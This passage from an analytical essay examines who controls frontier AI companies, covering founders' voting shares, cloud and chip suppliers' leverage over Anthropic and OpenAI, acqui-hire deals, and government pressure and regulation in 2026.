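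Other shareholders still pay for the results of decisions they don't control. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise such issues. If Meta pays the full amount, Zuckerberg will bear about $2.4 billion of the loss and the other owners about $15.6 billion. His share of the cost is smaller than his share of the votes, which is the usual argument against special voting shares.

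Zuckerberg was a programmer who left university to build a social network, so he counts here as a business founder rather than a founder-scientist. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, set up Meta's research laboratory in 2013 and ran it for years as an employee. He disagreed with the industry's bet on ever larger language models but could not set Meta's direction, and he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company.

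Elon Musk has even firmer control of SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026 and listed on the stock market in June. Before the purchase, he reportedly held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes, and he has kept control since the listing. He started xAI in 2023 with eleven other people, most of them researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Most of the eleven had left by early 2026. Their scientific reputations helped xAI raise money, but they never had enough votes to control it.

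SpaceX, which was founded in 2002 and has 22,000 employees, bought xAI when the start-up was three years old. SpaceX is an incumbent by age and size, so xAI has become an example of P5. But Musk controlled xAI both before and after the sale, so a study that counted only which company owned the model would wrongly record a transfer of power.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap, capable models surprised American competitors in early 2025, has no public shareholders. Chinese company records from 2024 showed that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held about 84% of it. If each share carries one vote, DeepSeek could issue new shares amounting to 40% of the enlarged company and Liang would still have a majority (0.84 × 0.6 ≈ 0.504). He made his money from High-Flyer, an investment fund that used AI to trade shares, and started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's profits and chips.

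Liang is hard to classify. He trained as an engineer and has signed some of DeepSeek's research papers with his staff, which makes him more of a scientist than Zuckerberg or Musk. But he was able to keep his votes because he had already become rich in finance, as few researchers have. Although High-Flyer existed before DeepSeek, it does not seem to fit P5, because it was a fund with a small staff and no position in AI to protect.

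### Which companies fit the claim

The table sorts the companies by who has the final say in formal votes. It defines an incumbent using the census studies' cut-offs of 21 years and 1,000 employees.

| Company | Who holds the deciding votes | Type of control | Does an incumbent own the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, and a trust that elects most directors | Founder-scientists and a trust | No |
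| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Foundation | No |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together | Founder-scientists, though not the ones who built its AI | Yes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Business founder | Yes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Musk | Business founder | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Liang | Between founder-scientist and business founder | No |

P5 is true of three of the six companies. Meta qualifies only because it turned 21 in 2025, and SpaceX only because it bought xAI, so only one company would have qualified at the end of 2024. The increase could reflect a shift towards incumbents, but young companies also become incumbents if they survive. OpenAI will reach the minimum age in 2036 and Anthropic in 2042, even if the same people still control them.

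The larger problem for the original argument is that it expects control to pass to shareholders and the boards they elect, but ordinary shareholders cannot choose the board at any of these companies against the wishes of a founder, a trust or a foundation. Even at the three incumbents, one or two founders can outvote everyone else. Veblen and Galbraith both expected founders to lose control as their companies grew, but special voting shares have so far prevented this.

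Anthropic is the clearest case of people who helped build the leading models also holding the deciding votes. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah all joined as researchers, and together they form a majority of Founder LLC. Among the other members, Tom Brown led the engineering of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, Jack Clark was a journalist, and Daniela Amodei managed people and policy. Scientists as a group are still not in charge, because the thousands who have joined Anthropic since then are employees without a Class F vote. Most of them are absorbed in the same sense as their counterparts at Google.

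Founders can also give up control by choice. DeepMind's founders agreed to sell the company, and Genentech's first owners gave up their majority in stages because drug trials were expensive. Anthropic's founders could also vote for a merger if the board approved it. The Class F share protects them from a buyer they don't want, but they could still need to sell.

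## Power from computing capacity, capital and the state

P5 could still be true in a weaker form. Amazon, Google and Microsoft cannot outvote Anthropic's founders or the foundation that controls OpenAI, but both AI companies depend on them for chips, money and customers. That dependence may give the three suppliers the kind of power Dara had in the earlier example, where her firm made the only part that would work in another company's product.

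### Who profits from an invention

In 1973 the British company EMI began selling the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body, in the United States. The scanner grew out of the work of Godfrey Hounsfield, an EMI research engineer. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, while later entrants continued to make money. The economist David Teece used this case in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* to show how the first company to sell an invention can end up with little of the profit.

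Teece explains who profits from an invention by how easily competitors can copy it and who owns its complementary assets, meaning whatever else a company needs to make and sell it, such as factories, distributors and repair shops. The original version of the paper, *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986), argued that when copying is easy, the profit may go to the owners of these assets instead of the inventor.

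Complementary assets differ in how much power they give their owners. Teece called an asset generic if it has many uses. Most of the equipment that makes running shoes is generic, so a shoe designer can switch manufacturers. An asset is cospecialised if it and the invention depend on each other, as with Mazda's rotary engine and the workshops that could repair it. Complementary assets matter less while designs are still changing. Once one design becomes standard, companies compete on price and volume, and access to the right assets becomes critical.

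Suppose an AI company can sell a certain amount of its model's work for $100, and the computing costs the supplier $40 to provide. The table shows who gets the remaining $60.

| | Many suppliers have suitable compute | Only one supplier has it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors have equally good models | Customers, because the price falls towards $40 | Mostly the supplier |
| Nobody can match the model | Mostly the AI company | Both, with $30 each if they bargain as equals |

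Teece wrote about profit, not control, but a supplier can also use its bargaining power to gain control over how a company uses its technology. For example, a supplier that could demand $30 might instead accept $20 and the exclusive right to sell the model.

### How scarce compute is

*Going Headless?* (2026) applies Teece's theory to "vertical" AI companies, which build products for one industry, and concludes that compute gives nobody much advantage because anyone can rent it. That is reasonable for a start-up that needs a few hundred chips, but frontier companies need far more. Anthropic told investors that customer demand "exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), citing a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus, said that the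 company was struggling to get enough capacity from cloud companies, which increasingly saw it as a competitor.

Compute at this scale is not fully interchangeable either. Amazon and Google design their own chips, and Anthropic says that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon has committed itself in turn by building a data-centre campus, Rainier, dedicated to Anthropic's models. Amazon's and Anthropic's investments are therefore partly cospecialised, meaning that each company would lose something if the other ended the relationship.

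Copying is fairly easy, which should favour the suppliers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch AI estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. But on Vercel, a platform for software developers, Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending in August 2026, even though downloadable models handled over half of the text.

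Anthropic has also kept much of the money its models earn. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 it had 85 cents of each dollar of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after marketing and partner fees. Training and research then took much of what remained. For now Anthropic seems closest to the bottom row of the table, with a few suppliers instead of one. A few months without a new model could move it to the top row.

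### Anthropic and the cloud companies

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, according to the final prospectus as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Some press reports put each stake lower, at roughly a tenth. At $83 a share, the two non-voting stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Amazon also held notes, a form of loan that it could exchange for more shares. Exchanging all of them would have raised its stake to 23.6%. Amazon can exchange them only while it owns no more than 12% of Anthropic. It can waive this limit but chose not to for the listing.

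Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". If it used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would still owe the other $21.3 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports a further $44.9 billion minimum for Microsoft. Spread evenly, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year.

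Customers can also buy Anthropic's models through their accounts with the three cloud companies, which collect the payment and keep a fee. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Hindustan Times gave 48% for the first half of 2026, which implies about 40% in the third quarter. One quarter is too little evidence to show that Anthropic is becoming less dependent on the cloud companies.

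The cloud companies' fees look large. Anthropic's payments to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when sales through the three cloud companies came to about $7.8 billion. If nearly all of the increase went to those companies, they kept roughly a third of what customers paid, but other partners may have received some of the increase.

The cloud companies could use this position to deliver chips late, give their own models priority access to chips, or steer customers towards those models, which in Google's case means Gemini. Anthropic warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and may learn enough about its compute needs to compete better. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these investments as FTC chair, told Axios that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

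Their loans and investments come with conditions too. NDTV Profit reported that Amazon would release up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic met targets for computing capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Such targets give Anthropic a reason to sell more, so Google could influence the company without having a shareholder vote. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts.

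The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for equipment. The debt carries 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues it while in breach of the agreement. With interest compounded quarterly, $1 billion left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

### What limits the suppliers

Google owns part of Anthropic, so it would lose money by harming the company. If Google delivered chips late and Anthropic's share price fell 5% as a result, Google's stake would lose about $7.4 billion in value. The delay would be profitable only if Google's own AI business gained more than that. This incentive weakens if Google sells its shares, and it does little to stop Google from favouring Gemini in small ways that would barely affect Anthropic's share price.

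Contracts limit the suppliers less than their length suggests. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, according to Sean, and it can leave the Amazon agreement if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. These terms spare Anthropic from paying for missing chips but do not guarantee delivery. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

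Anthropic's best protection is having several suppliers. Its minimum commitments to the three cloud companies make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure it has signed up for. It runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and uses software to assign work among them. Under its new Anthropic Direct programme, partners find the land and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

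Some of these alternatives bring new dependence. Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, which owns xAI and is controlled by Elon Musk. Either side could end the version of the deal announced in May 2026 with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Under those terms, Musk had more power to interrupt Anthropic's work than any outside shareholder. All four chip families also rely on factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which Anthropic says has at times failed to meet demand, so having four chip suppliers offers less protection when TSMC falls short.

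Money also helps. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion. It could pay its $69.8 billion of commitments for the year from 30 September out of those savings, so capital is not its scarcest resource, in Galbraith's terms.

### OpenAI's suppliers and its need for money

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider until early 2025. Since then, OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's services and a reported $300 billion of Oracle's, and has signed large deals with Amazon and other suppliers. It must still pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total (Peterson, 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*).

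In 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI reportedly helped end an acquisition that Microsoft had no vote to block. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, for about $3 billion. The contract gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology, reportedly including technology that OpenAI acquired, and Microsoft sold a competing coding tool. The purchase collapsed in July, and news reports named these rights as a cause.

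OpenAI depends more on new capital than Anthropic does. Peterson cites a *Financial Times* report of a private presentation that projected a $278 billion shortfall for OpenAI between 2026 and 2030. Much of OpenAI's money comes from companies that sell it compute. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $110 billion of the $122 billion in funding it announced in March 2026, and Amazon attached conditions to most of its commitment. Peterson points out that investors who also sell compute can gain from those sales as well as from their shares. Such an investor might want OpenAI to buy more chips even when other shareholders don't.

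High valuations add to the pressure. Peterson calculated what OpenAI would have to earn to justify its March 2026 price of $852 billion. If investors want 15% a year and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash, OpenAI needs yearly sales of about $1.32 trillion after ten years. If they want 10% and 40% of revenue becomes free cash, it needs $347 billion. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, but even the lower figure is more than fourteen times OpenAI's sales in March, which were running at about $24 billion a year. A company that planned to slow down would find it hard to raise money at such a price, whoever held the votes.

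### Scientists who start their own companies

The eight engineers who left Shockley's laboratory needed $1.4 million to start again. Well-known AI researchers can raise a thousand times that sum and keep control. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, the month after he left OpenAI. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab the next year, and she reportedly has enough board votes to outvote all the other directors. Yann LeCun founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, and former staff of Anthropic, xAI and Google helped found Humans&.

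The last column of the table compares each company's money with Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, which was $9.86 billion, or about $107 million a day.

| Company | Money raised | Chip or cloud companies among the reported investors | Days of Anthropic's compute spending it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion by April 2025 | Alphabet and Nvidia | 28 |
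| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion in July 2025 | Nvidia and AMD | 19 |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion in March 2026 | Nvidia | 10 |
| Humans& | $480 million in January 2026 | Nvidia | 4 |

Suppliers both bought shares in these companies and sold them compute. Google agreed to provide Safe Superintelligence with Google's AI chips, and Thinking Machines made a large chip deal with Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia appears in every row, but it sells chips to almost everyone and has less reason than Google to favour one AI model over another.

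Sutskever has argued that his company, Safe Superintelligence, has more compute for research than its size suggests, because its competitors spend so much on products and customers. Anthropic's figures only partly support this. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill serving customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use. That is about twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total by April 2025. Sutskever could still be right if the next advance depends more on a new idea than on a larger training run.

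Founders who kept voting control still lost colleagues to other companies. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence and, when Sutskever refused, hired his co-founder Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines lost its co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta in 2025, and two more co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Scientists can therefore leave a frontier company and stay independent of its owners if they accept much less compute and can keep their colleagues. Nobody yet knows whether their new companies can stay independent once they try to train frontier models.

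### Hiring the founders and licensing the technology

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, started Inflection AI in 2022 and raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, much of it for chips. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of his roughly 70 staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology. Microsoft did not buy the company, which continued under a new chief executive.

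Several large companies copied the arrangement. The payments in the table come from news reports.

| Start-up | Large company and date | Who moved | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | Microsoft, March 2024 | Suleyman and most of the staff | $650 million |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | Chief executive David Luan and much of the team | $330 million |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas and some researchers | $2.7 billion |
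| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | Chief executive Varun Mohan and a small group of engineers | $2.4 billion |

Hiring a start-up's staff and licensing its technology is faster for a large company than buying the start-up, because authorities can make it wait for approval before it completes a big merger, while new staff can start work almost immediately. A non-exclusive licence also lets the start-up sell the same technology to others, which makes the deal look less like a purchase. The start-up's investors get much of the payment, but staff who stay behind may get little. At Windsurf, Google's money went to the investors and the people it hired. Many remaining employees expected to get little until another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of the business a few days later.

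Shazeer's career shows that a scientist who leaves a large company can end up back there. He helped invent the transformer at Google, left in 2021 when the company would not release a chatbot he had built, and returned three years later to help lead its work on Gemini. By the definition used here, Google absorbed him twice. He became far richer by leaving and coming back, and The Wall Street Journal reported that he personally made hundreds of millions of dollars.

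Four deals cannot show how often this happens. Companies in trouble are more likely to accept such an offer, and Character.AI said at the time that it would rely more on other companies' models. Training its own had become expensive for a company its size. This fits Teece's theory, since the founders had the ideas and the buyers had the compute.

Regulators have mostly accepted that these deals can be mergers, but they have not stopped them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that a team and its know-how could count as a business, so it could review the Inflection deal as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor. Germany's competition office agreed that the deal was a merger, but Inflection did too little business in Germany for the office to intervene. The European Commission dropped its own review after the EU's top court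 limited its power to examine small deals.

In the United States, the FTC reportedly looked into the Inflection and Adept deals, and the Justice Department into Google's deal with Character.AI. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in January 2026 that the agency would examine whether companies were using such arrangements to avoid merger review. By then none of these inquiries had undone a deal. Even if a challenge succeeded, the deal would be hard to reverse, because a regulator can order a company to give up a licence but cannot easily send researchers back to a start-up they chose to leave.

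In 2025 the British competition authority decided that Microsoft had "material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. It also found no grounds to investigate Google's or Amazon's minority stakes in Anthropic as mergers. These findings are probably the best official description of the cloud companies' position, although Google and Amazon have since invested much more.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

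Governments have powers that no supplier has, and the United States tried several of them on Anthropic in early 2026. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. He also threatened to call Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage. Dario Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated his company's model as essential and the other as a danger.

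Hegseth chose the label and also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have large defence contracts, and could have cut off Anthropic's compute. The formal order was narrower, and the three companies said they would keep selling Anthropic's models to other customers. The episode shows how a government could use the owners of scarce assets to put pressure on a company it does not control.

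Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the measures, finding it likely that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the California case ended on 27 August with a ruling that the designation was unlawful retaliation. AllMind, an investment research site, gives the ruling only one line, so this is weak confirmation and the scope of the decision is unclear. A win in California would not by itself cancel the second designation, which Anthropic was fighting in Washington.

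If AllMind is right, the courts stopped one use of state power but left others intact. The Pentagon could still buy from companies that accepted its terms. The ruling also did not settle whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to remove safety limits from a model, because Hegseth never used it. The government was weaker in practice because its classified networks were already running Anthropic's models, so Donald Trump gave agencies six months to replace them.

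### Voluntary promises and enforceable rules

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to stronger internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, though the company would face embarrassment. Directors could still find it harder to ignore an auditor's warning after their company has publicly agreed to outside audits.

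Ordinary law gives American officials more options. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company made its prospectus public. The agency can investigate a company without owning shares in it or offering it a contract. The orders it can issue afterwards depend on whether it finds that the company broke an existing law, and no federal law yet sets general safety standards for frontier models.

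Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask a company to reduce a serious risk or to withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more.

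Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion of revenue in 2025, so the largest fine the Commission could impose in 2026 would be about $138 million. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, which would push the limit for the following year above $1 billion. That is a large sum, but less than the company spends on compute in two weeks. Losing the European market would cost far more, so the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn matters more than the fine. The Commission cannot decide what Anthropic builds in San Francisco or offers outside Europe, though companies sometimes prefer to follow one set of rules everywhere.

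### Whether a state could override everyone

A government willing to change the law could override both owners and scientists. The United States did this with plutonium in 1946, and it could seize model weights and data centres if it paid for them, as the Constitution requires. Special voting shares would not prevent this, because a founder with 50.1% of the votes can outvote only other shareholders. A government could also ban a type of training run, which would require researchers only to stop.

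A state cannot easily make researchers continue their work. If it seized a frontier company, it would get the current models, but these would lose their lead within months. The government would then face the problem Hart and Moore describe for lenders, because it would need the researchers to build the next model, and many could refuse or move to a competitor abroad. The Manhattan Project's scientists worked willingly because they feared Germany, and many left when the war ended.

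Some governments can also stop people leaving. Early in 2026, while China was reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus, Chinese officials reportedly barred two of its founders from travelling abroad. In April they ordered the companies to undo the sale, although the owners had agreed a price and the founders wanted to go.
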